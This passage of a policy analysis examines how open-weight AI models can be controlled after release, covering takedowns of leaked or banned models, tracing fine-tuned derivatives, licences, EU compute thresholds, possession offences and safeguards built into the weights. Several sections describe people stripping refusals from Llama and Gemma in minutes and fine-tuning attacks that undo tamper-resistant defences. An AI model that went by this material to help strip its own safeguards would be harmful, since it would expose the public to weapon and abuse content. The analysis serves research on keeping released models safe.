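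### Changing the default version

The closest thing to Geth's default setting is the version of a model that a hub such as Hugging Face provides when a user doesn't specify one. Hugging Face keeps a history of each model's files. A program that requests a model by name normally gets the latest version, and common software checks for a newer one when it loads the model. If a developer replaces a faulty file, many users will therefore switch to the new one without noticing.

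Other users will keep the old version. A careful company often sets its software to load one exact version so that a product does not change overnight, and it will keep getting the old file as long as that version remains in the history. Someone working offline will see no change. A new default therefore reaches only people who have no particular attachment to the old version, so it helps after an honest mistake but does little to prevent deliberate misuse.

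### Dropping support in serving software

The makers of the programs that run models could refuse to support a particular model. These programs need code for each model's design, and removing that code would stop new versions from loading the file. Something similar happened for technical reasons in August 2023, when llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, adopted a new file format and its new versions could no longer open old files. Users could convert their files or keep the old program.

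Someone determined to keep a banned model could do the same, or restore the deleted code, since the leading programs are open source. This would become more inconvenient over the years, because an old program gets no security fixes and may not work on new chips. But many models share a design, so dropping support for one design would also break harmless models. A program that checked for a specific file would miss a copy with slightly altered weights.

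### Releasing a corrected model

A developer can also publish a corrected model and hope that people switch to it. Users have good reason to switch if the correction helps them, for example by stopping the model from writing insecure code, but they have a reason to keep the old model if the correction removes something they want.

For example, in November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, having filtered sexual images out of its training data much more strictly than before. Many users complained that the new model was worse at drawing people, and kept using version 1.5 and its many derivatives. Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1 two weeks later.

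## What do takedowns of code and model files achieve?

Takedowns make software harder for casual users to find and can interrupt its upkeep, but determined users usually still get a copy. GitHub's removal of the Tornado Cash code in 2022 lasted about six weeks and had no effect on the pools. When sites have removed AI models, volunteers have re-uploaded many of them, often to a different site. A takedown should work better against a very large model, because few people can afford to distribute one, but most removals so far have involved much smaller files.

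### GitHub and the Tornado Cash code

On the day of the sanctions in August 2022, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers share code, removed the main Tornado Cash repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history). It also closed the accounts of the main developers, which took down their other code contributions, according to EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The pools kept running, and the source code did not even disappear from GitHub. CryptoPotato's *Researchers Reupload Sanctioned Tornado Cash Code on GitHub* notes that other people's forks had stayed up. (On GitHub, a fork is just a linked copy of a repository.)

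Matthew Green, who teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, then published another copy with EFF's support. EFF later told a court that the removal had hindered Green's teaching and that the government could have dealt with illegal uses of the mixer without affecting the code on GitHub.

According to National Law Review, OFAC's guidance of 13 September made clear that publishing the code was in itself lawful. GitHub restored the repositories nine days later, at first in read-only form. Its caution was understandable, because the guidance dealt with people who copy code and left unclear whether a company could host an account for the sanctioned organisation itself. But the takedown had removed only the best-known copy of code that remained legal to publish.

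A removal can also draw attention to the code. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) had GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program that downloads online videos. People quickly posted new copies, and one person used a quirk of GitHub to make the code appear in GitHub's own public archive of takedown notices. GitHub reinstated the project the next month, after the developers removed references to particular videos. EFF, which represented the developers, maintained that the references did not infringe copyright.

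Those extra copies would not have stayed useful for long, because YouTube changes its site often and youtube-dl stops working unless somebody updates it. The RIAA could have done real damage by driving away the maintainers, however many copies of the old version remained.

### The LLaMA leak and the notices that followed

In February 2023 Meta offered approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, its first Llama model. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and people began sharing them over BitTorrent, a system in which each downloader also sends pieces of the file to others. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), two US senators complained that the model had become available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight."

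Meta responded with copyright notices. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US website avoids liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material that a copyright owner reports. The user can send a counter-notice, and the site may then restore the material unless the owner sues within about two weeks. Hugging Face's public list, *Takedown notices*, shows that Meta wrote to the company on 6 March. Two weeks later, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository containing a short program for downloading the weights from elsewhere.

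The notice to GitHub included only one link, but GitHub disabled 403 repositories. Meta's agent had written that, judging by a sample, all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original. When a sender makes that claim and the network has more than 100 repositories, GitHub applies the notice to the whole network.

The llama-dl developer sent a counter-notice arguing that the content did not qualify for copyright protection. GitHub restored the content, and Meta seems to have taken no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. No court therefore had to decide whether copyright protects model weights.

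The LLaMA weights stayed on BitTorrent, which had no host to notify, and by the middle of March programmers were running the smallest model on laptops. The takedown notices may still have discouraged companies from using LLaMA, since they had no licence to use it commercially. That July Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available for most commercial uses.

### Anthropic's notice of 2026

Three years later, GitHub made a much larger removal under the same rule. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included internal source code in a release of Claude Code, its programming tool. The leak contained nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code, and copies spread across GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The leak did not include any model weights.

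PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories after Anthropic sent a DMCA notice claiming that most forks infringed. But the named repository belonged to a network that also included forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository. TechDefused reports that Anthropic withdrew the notice for everything except the named repository and 96 forks, which together made up about 1 percent of the repositories GitHub had disabled.

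That correction also weakens the episode as evidence that leaked code spreads widely within a few days. Most of the removed repositories were probably ordinary forks whose owners had done nothing wrong, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* treats them as copies and adaptations of the leaked code. The article also reports, more reliably, that a programmer had already used AI to rewrite the leaked code in different languages. A notice against exact copies would not obviously cover such a rewrite.

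### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its replacement

The company Runway released the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022. The following year, David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford, found links to child abuse images in LAION, the dataset used to train it. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) asks why large companies were distributing models that may have learned from such images. Thiel urged hosts to stop distributing the "tainted models".

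Runway deleted the model from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024. It called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, and did not mention the abuse images.

By 7 September a volunteer account had put the same model back on Hugging Face under almost the same name. The download counter on Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page, which covers roughly the preceding month, showed 3.77 million at one point in 2025 and 2.36 million later that year. Automated systems account for many of these downloads, but the withdrawal did not end the model's use.

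The deletion briefly inconvenienced people. A user called aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum why the model's page returned an error, and asked the company to reset the licence permission. Another user replied that Runway had deleted the repository and gave the address of a copy.

Hugging Face had not banned the model, so the volunteers could advertise their copy openly. A publisher that withdraws its upload therefore achieves little unless the site also rejects replacements.

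### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned a whole class of models in 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Its card processor cut it off, and Civitai announced that it would pause card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Customers used cards to buy the site's currency, which they spent on generating images.

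On 22 May Civitai said it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, whether or not the content was sexual. Its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), said the removals were required to continue talks with new payment partners and had to be finished that week.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models as a result, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which took the figure from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from just before the ban, cites a company update on child abuse material in which Civitai reported removing five to ten models a month. The two figures cover different kinds of content, but the difference in scale suggests that the threat to Civitai's income led to far more removals than complaints about individual models did.

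Payment companies could do this without finding any offending files, because they could threaten the whole site's income and leave it to decide how to comply. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models that July for the same reason. Civitai later regained ordinary card payments on a separate service, which it credited to its stricter moderation. Threatening income is much less effective against volunteers who charge nothing and store their files on someone else's servers.

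### What happened to the removed models

Civitai had given uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before deletion. Volunteers were already organising on the chat service Discord to save them, and someone wrote a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media soon found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there. That is roughly a tenth of the 50,000, excluding private copies and copies on other sites. It is the closest available figure to a survival rate, but it comes from one reporter's search rather than a systematic count.

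Wagner and Cetinic also point out in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) that a ban cannot undo earlier downloads. Three studies from 2026 provide larger counts, but these are easy to overinterpret.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight model-sharing sites and identified 23,947 image models made for purposes that at least one site prohibits or restricts, mostly sexual images. They report that 41 percent of these models were mirrored from elsewhere. But 8,318 of the 9,760 mirrored models were on a single archive site, which contains only mirrored models. On the other seven sites, about 9 percent of the identified models were mirrored.

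Wang and colleagues also found that 997 of the models in the archive, or 12 percent, had already been banned on Civitai. That is a share of the archive, not the share of banned models that survive. Calculating the survival rate would require starting from a list of everything Civitai banned and looking for each item.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a section of 4chan where people request nonconsensual sexual images of real people. Users posted working links to 1,451 sexual models, nearly all of them through one archive. The original site had deleted 63 percent of these models at least once. Cui and colleagues collected only links that still worked, so their sample leaves out every model that a takedown successfully removed. The sample still shows that people who want these images routinely use models that another site has deleted.

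Language models follow a similar pattern. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed the safeguards, along with 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Three accounts had made 52 percent of the copies. 10a Labs concludes that the models will persist whatever happens to the originals. That is likely, but the study counted copies and did not track what happened after a deletion. In a partial counterexample, one of the three accounts, with 11 percent of the copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data.

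### The sizes of the files

When Tornado Cash launched, Ethereum limited a contract to 24,576 bytes of compiled code. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, about 80 million times as much. Anyone can paste a contract that small into an email, but distributing the model to many people takes a lot of storage and bandwidth.

The table assumes a download speed of 100 megabits per second and a cost to the host of 5 cents per gigabyte sent, a fairly typical cloud price for large volumes.

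| File | Size | One download | Cost of sending 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest permitted contract | 24.6 kilobytes | 0.002 seconds | Less than 1 cent |
| Typical add-on for an image model | 100 megabytes | 8 seconds | $5 |
| 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 4 gigabytes | 5 minutes | $200 |
| Largest LLaMA model of 2023 at 16 bits | 130 gigabytes | 3 hours | $6,500 |
| Trillion-parameter model at 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | $100,000 |

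Hugging Face normally covers these costs for public models, and a volunteer who lost access to it would struggle to host the largest ones elsewhere. BitTorrent divides the cost among the downloaders, as it did for LLaMA, but only while enough of them keep sharing the complete file. A few large hubs therefore have some control over very large models, which no website ever had over the Tornado Cash code. Their control is temporary because storage gets cheaper and compression can cut the file to a quarter of its size.

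The models that hubs have tried to remove are mostly at the small end of the table. About 95 percent of those that Wang and colleagues found are LoRAs, small files of adjustments that a user loads together with a general image model. A LoRA is useless without a general model, but the popular general models are legal and have been downloaded millions of times. Size therefore offers very little protection against deepfakes, though it might offer some against a dangerous frontier model.

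Even the small files often depend on a hub. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to just 942 repositories on Hugging Face, which 424 accounts had uploaded. Two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files. Identical files have identical fingerprints, so Hugging Face could find many such copies automatically. Wagner and Cetinic had a list of fingerprints for the models Civitai deleted, and Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share such lists. The lists would still miss altered copies, so they would mostly catch careless uploaders.

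Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the copies. Its rules prohibit sexual content made without consent but do not explicitly prohibit models of real people. Political pressure on the company has since grown. In July 2026, a letter from Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited tests of nine popular image-editing tools that run in a browser on Hugging Face. Seven readily undressed a clothed woman in a photograph.

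### Casual users, determined users and upkeep

A takedown affects casual users more when the replacement is hard to find. Anyone who searches for Stable Diffusion 1.5 will find the volunteers' copy. But the re-uploaded Civitai models have names like "LORA" or "Test model", and searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name does not reveal them. A user has to know about a separate index, look up the deleted model there and follow a link. That probably stops many people who would have made an image on impulse, although no study seems to have measured how many.

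A takedown hardly slows down anyone who already takes part in a community built around these models. One member who knows about the index can post a link for everyone else, as the 4chan users did.

The ban on models of real people also protects ordinary victims less than it seems to. Cui and colleagues found that 98.6 percent of the sexual LoRAs that imitate a particular person depicted female celebrities, who have many photographs available for training. But 56 percent of the targets in the forum's images and videos were not famous. Newer general models can work from a single photograph, so an abuser does not need a model of the victim. Deleting the celebrity models helps the women they depict, but it does little to protect a student from a classmate who has one picture of her.

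Upkeep matters much less for models than for most software, and the volunteers have not changed the Stable Diffusion 1.5 files since September 2024. The takedown broke programs that downloaded the model from Runway's old address, but their owners only had to change one line to fix them.

Takedowns could still discourage people from making new models by taking away their audience and income, but there is little sign of this on Civitai so far. Wang and colleagues counted 451 prohibited models created there in April 2025, when the site first tightened its rules, and 446 in May. But the ban on models of real people came only at the end of that period, and the count probably leaves out models that Civitai deleted before the researchers looked.

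Additions to the archive spiked on April 24, the day after Civitai announced its new rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers may have been choosing a more tolerant site. Since the archive consists entirely of mirrored models, it seems more likely that archivists copied them in bulk, in which case the developers could have kept uploading to Civitai.

### Costs to research and free expression

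Takedowns also remove material by mistake. Anthropic's notice disabled thousands of non-infringing repositories because of one sentence about forks. Anthropic caught the error and withdrew most of the notice, so the owners got their repositories back within days. If a company doesn't catch its mistake, a developer has to send a counter-notice and risk a lawsuit to get a repository restored.

Takedowns also put political expression at risk. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. For one removal, the company published a redacted request and revealed more only after journalists had reported on a draft of the study. It said the request came from the rights holder. The company also removed a model named after Winnie the Pooh, a character Xi's critics use to mock him, but published no request for that removal. The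 software's licence may have justified these removals, but outsiders could not check.

Hugging Face's public list contains ten notices from March 2023 to July 2024, which is very few for a site of its size. This suggests that most removals happen under the site's own rules, which leave less of a public record than legal notices do.

Payment companies are even less accountable, because they don't have to publish their requests or hear appeals. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes the same kind of pressure on Itch.io, a site for independent games, and argues that it harms art and communication. It also acknowledges that some of the Civitai models had caused real harm. But Civitai's ban went far beyond the harmful models. It also covered harmless pictures and at least two models of Vladimir Putin, which somebody could have used for satire. A rule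 against sexual models of identifiable people would have allowed those, but a site with a week to satisfy a payment company has little reason to draw such distinctions.

Losing a model also hinders research. Many published experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and researchers need the same weights to repeat them or to check what the model learned from the abuse images in its training data. A site could restrict a withdrawn model to approved researchers, but LLaMA's weights leaked when they were shared that way.

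## How far can control follow fine-tuned derivatives?

Control can follow derivatives onto public sites and into businesses, but it hardly reaches private computers. Researchers who can examine a derivative can usually tell which model it came from, and the law can reach companies that publish or sell one. Once somebody has changed a model at home, the only practical limits are those built into the weights. The most durable limit comes from leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

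Copied smart contracts are easier to track than fine-tuned models. A copy of the Tornado Cash code behaves like the original, and a program can find exact copies by comparing them byte by byte. If someone modifies the copy, other programmers can read the change. But someone has to run a fine-tuned model to find out whether it has become better at poetry or stopped refusing to write malware.

### How many derivatives there are

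Alibaba's Qwen family has the most derivatives. Constellation Research quotes a count of 151,448 from Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, and 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) gives more than 170,000 from Hugging Face's fall report. People uploaded 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives, and the ratios in the summer report imply about 58,000 for Meta's.

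Alibaba's own count of Qwen derivatives is more than 300,000, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). That figure may include models on other sites, or derivatives of derivatives. Lambert and Brand count more strictly, leaving out models with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted for local use. By their count, Qwen's share of new derivatives still rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. They identify a derivative by a tag in which the uploader names the parent, so they miss private models and those uploaded without that tag.

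A derivative can have several parents. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded parent-to-child links, which cover fine-tuning, merging, compression and add-on files such as LoRAs. There are more links than models, so some models must have more than one recorded parent.

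By the end of July 2026, 85.6 percent of the public models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 percent accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). An authority could therefore cover nearly all downloads by watching that 1.5 percent, about 44,000 repositories. That would be enough to follow what businesses use, but it could miss a dangerous derivative, which might do harm after a single download.

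Derivatives also make it harder to separate Chinese models from American ones. Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in those seven months were adapted from Chinese models through fine-tuning, compression or other changes. A ban that extended to derivatives, like the one in the Senate's defence bill, would therefore cover many models released by American companies.

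### How easily people remove safeguards

Removing a model's safeguards used to take time and expertise but has become much easier, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested this in May 2026. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of the investigation, reports that the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a publicly available tool and no specialist hardware. Altered models responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child abuse.

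The tool's creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called this a known problem for all open models and said it evaluates its models before launch.

The tests measured whether the models would answer. They are weaker evidence of how much the answers would help a criminal, because a model that no longer refuses is still limited by its knowledge. But refusals taught at the end of training are easy to remove, and once one person has made an altered version, everyone else can download it. Such refusals therefore protect mainly against people who don't look for an altered version.

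### Identifying the parent

People have sometimes identified a derivative by an unusual skill it shared with the original model. In 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. It could read ancient Chinese characters from bamboo slips, a skill that a Chinese team had given its own model, MiniCPM, using unpublished scans. Llama3-V also made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The students apologised and withdrew their model.

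A developer can plant such a fingerprint on purpose by training a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, but later changes to the model can erase it. Casper and colleagues report that the watermarks developers put in weights to mark a model's output can become undetectable after ordinary fine-tuning, merging, pruning (deleting less important weights) or rounding.

Other tests need no preparation. One, by Nikolic and colleagues, gives two models the same prompts and checks whether their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tried it on 160 pairs made up of a parent model and its derivative, and on 2,400 unrelated pairs. The test identified 146 of the 160 related pairs (91.25 percent recall) and wrongly flagged one unrelated pair (99.32 percent precision).

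That is impressive, but false alarms add up when an auditor searches a whole site. One in 2,400 across Hugging Face's 3 million public models would be 1,250 false alarms for each parent. They would hardly matter in a search for Qwen's 170,000 derivatives. If a banned model had only 50 derivatives, however, the test would find about 46 of them among some 1,300 suspects. (A single false alarm is too few to pin down the true rate, which could be much lower or higher.)

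The answers can show that two models are related without showing which came first, and that matters when two companies accuse each other of copying. Li and colleagues settle the order with a third model from the same family. Their method treats each model as a point in space, with its weights as coordinates:

1. Two people who fine-tune the same parent for different purposes usually move away from it in unrelated directions. Seen from the parent, the directions to its two children therefore have almost nothing in common.
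2. Seen from one child, the parent and the other child lie in partly the same direction, because the way to the other child leads back towards the parent.
3. The method measures this overlap from each of the two disputed models and picks the one with the lower score as the parent.

Let ρ be the overlap between the two children's changes, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. Let λ be the size of the disputed child's change divided by the size of the other child's. Then:

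overlap seen from the parent = ρ

overlap seen from the child = (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

For two unrelated changes of equal size, ρ is 0 and λ is 1, so the parent scores 0 and the child about 0.71, a clear difference. But if the disputed child has changed only a tenth as much as the other one and ρ is 0.1, the child scores 0 and the parent 0.1, so the method gets the order wrong.

The method chose the right parent in 95.3 percent of decisions when tested on 176 language models from 16 families. The evaluation took about eight hours on one graphics card. It relied on the ancestry that uploaders had declared for their models, and somebody has to identify a model's family before using the method.

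Casper and colleagues list several changes that existing methods handle badly. It is hard to measure how much each parent contributed to a merged model. A model trained on another's answers may share none of its weights. Somebody may also deliberately disguise a model. Li and colleagues found that their signal survived random noise and light pruning, but a determined copier could try much more. Long chains of fine-tuning are a further complication, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that have gone through three rounds.

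Without a confession, tracing can also be inconclusive. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Qwen, citing a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' weights. Huawei denied the claim, and outside critics questioned whether the measure could distinguish copying from coincidence.

All these methods require either the suspect model's weights or the ability to query it. An auditor can get one or the other for a public upload or a commercial chatbot, but normally has neither for a copy on someone's home computer.

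### Licences that bind derivatives

Some developers use licences to pass conditions on to derivatives. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the licence, start the model's name with "Llama" and follow Meta's rules on acceptable use. Qwen has the most derivatives of any model family, but most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which passes on very few obligations and lets people distribute their changes under different terms.

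Developers often ignore licence conditions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent model to derivative, often in breach of the parent's terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt and colleagues, 2025) followed models into applications and found that developers replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence in 35.5 percent of the steps from model to application.

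Much of this mislabelling is probably careless, since uploaders can pick a licence from a menu without reading the parent model's. A wrong label doesn't prove that anyone used the model in a forbidden way, but the next user may never learn of the original conditions.

Licences work best against companies with a reputation to protect. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. After people learned that Cursor had built Composer 2 on that model, some accused it of breaking the licence. Moonshot replied that Cursor was using the model through an authorised hosting partner. The licence gave people a reason to consult Moonshot, but only after someone had identified the model. A person who removes a model's safeguards at home has no commercial reputation to lose and may be impossible to identify.

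### The EU's one-third threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a person or company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider and take on a developer's duties for the modification. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A common estimate of training computation is:

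operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

Llama 3.3, for example, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴.

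| Change | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes on a graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1/35,000,000 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1/500,000 |
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1/17,000 |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | All of it |

The ten minutes in the first row are the most that the Financial Times needed to remove Llama's safeguards. The same card would have to run for more than 600 years to reach the threshold. (The withdrawn American rule on closed weights had a similar gap, because it too measured the computation that went into a change.)

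The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet its compute threshold. It had a good reason to set the threshold high, since a low one would have classed thousands of hobbyists as providers, most of whom are doing something harmless like teaching a model Welsh. But the amount of computation used is a poor way to distinguish those hobbyists from someone who removes safeguards. A rule against knowingly publishing a model without its safeguards would fit the problem better, although it would also catch researchers who need such models to study attacks. Neither that rule nor the Commission's power to order a recall would affect unpublished copies.

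### Offences of possessing a model

Criminal law can apply to a private copy, whoever made it and however little computation it took. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, includes an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

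This means a prosecutor doesn't have to show which model a derivative came from. The offence could cover an add-on file of a few megabytes as well as a complete model. Police still have to find the file, and will mostly do so when searching a suspect's devices for other reasons. The offence may therefore discourage people from sharing such models openly more than it stops those who already keep them in private.

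The purpose of these models also makes the offence workable. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to own one, apart from organisations that test for abuse, and in November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers do that work lawfully. People can misuse ordinary image models, but the definition excludes them because nobody made or adapted them for abuse. A similar offence for hacking would be much harder to write, since a network's defenders may need the same unrestricted model as its attackers.

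### Training a model to resist modification

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests near the end of its training. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, and a little fine-tuning can make it accessible again. Some researchers therefore simulate the attacker during training. They fine-tune a temporary copy on harmful examples, measure how much dangerous ability returns, and adjust the original so that the next attempt recovers less.

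Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples.) Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this defence and one other, and found that small changes to an attack's settings could defeat them. Che and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and could undo even the best of them within 16 steps.

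Casper and colleagues find that, across the field, inventors often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in outside tests the best defence has withstood only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The gap between reported and tested results can arise without dishonesty, because inventors have to choose which attacks to test, while a real attacker can keep trying until something works.

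Cheng, Contente and colleagues propose a more ambitious lock in *Reclaiming "Open AI"* (2024). People would run the model on their own machines but need fresh permission from its owner to get a useful answer to each request. An owner who stopped granting permissions would in effect recall the model. The lock works only if someone who has the weights and a large collection of authorised answers still cannot build an unlocked version, and nobody has shown that for a large language model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, whereas one candidate technique, running a model in encrypted form, can practically handle only tens of millions, according to Casper and colleagues.

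### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to restore. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. They flagged documents that contained terms from a list, then used a small language model to judge many of those flagged. This filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

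The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about biological threats and about as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times as much as models with earlier defences added after training.

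The attack was nevertheless cheap. It took 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million operations, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A data-centre processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under nine hours, which costs about $26 at $3 an hour. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that such attacks may cost only tens of dollars. A filtered model's main protection is the difficulty of finding the right text. Nobody has established how much of an obstacle that is, though it should stop an amateur more often than a trained biologist.

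An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a document that contained the answer. This is a serious weakness because models now routinely search the web. But human experts search their own subject better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model's lack of knowledge would still be a handicap. They know of no direct test of this on large models.

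Other experiments give a mixed picture:

- Researchers at Anthropic (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Random guessing would have scored 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of what the model had known.
- Wei and colleagues (2025) examined Evo 2, an open model of DNA whose developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants. Fine-tuning quickly restored some of the missing ability, and traces of it were present even before fine-tuning, probably because the model had learned related biology.
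- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model was as weak on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. The effect grew with the size of the model.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole fields of knowledge and less well on narrow scientific topics or general habits, such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests. It is also unclear how to filter out hacking without making a model worse at defending computers, because both depend on knowing where software is weak. Kawin Ethayarajh, of the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that a model with no knowledge of dangerous subjects might fail to recognize when somebody is using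 it for harm.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles in which it had to break into a system and find hidden text.

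The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "High" risk in both fields. In biology, it did only slightly better than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI had also filtered some dangerous biology out of gpt-oss's training data. According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found that filter ineffective, which seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how, so it is hard to tell whether the filters differed in quality or the attack on gpt-oss was stronger. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on text about a subject, while OpenAI also rewarded its model for completing tasks and gave it web access, which may have provided much of the missing information.

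The study is the best example so far of testing the derivative as well as the original. But its comparison with other open models has a drawback. If each laboratory may release a model slightly more dangerous than the best one available, successive releases can add up to a large increase in danger, even if each release passes its test. A fixed limit on capability would avoid this. OpenAI's comparison with o3 partly served as such a limit, because it tied the result to a level of risk the company had already defined.

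### What a developer has to decide before release

Only limits built into a model can control a private copy of a derivative that no one else knows exists. A possession offence also covers that copy, but it can't be enforced until the police find it. Among built-in limits, filtering the training data has held up better than training a model to resist modification, but someone with the missing information and enough patience can still supply it to the model.

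Developers therefore have to act before they release the weights. They have to choose what to filter before training begins, often months before anybody knows how capable the model will be. They then attack the finished model by fine-tuning it, while they can still keep the weights private. They also have to plant any fingerprint before release, or later derivatives won't inherit it. Casper and colleagues suggest giving a limited group access first, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses before committing to a full release.

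Few developers report doing these things. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten leading developers. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, two of them in three sentences or fewer. Only OpenAI reported attacking its own model by fine-tuning it. None mentioned training the model to resist modification, releasing it in stages or making derivatives traceable. Some may have taken such steps without reporting them.

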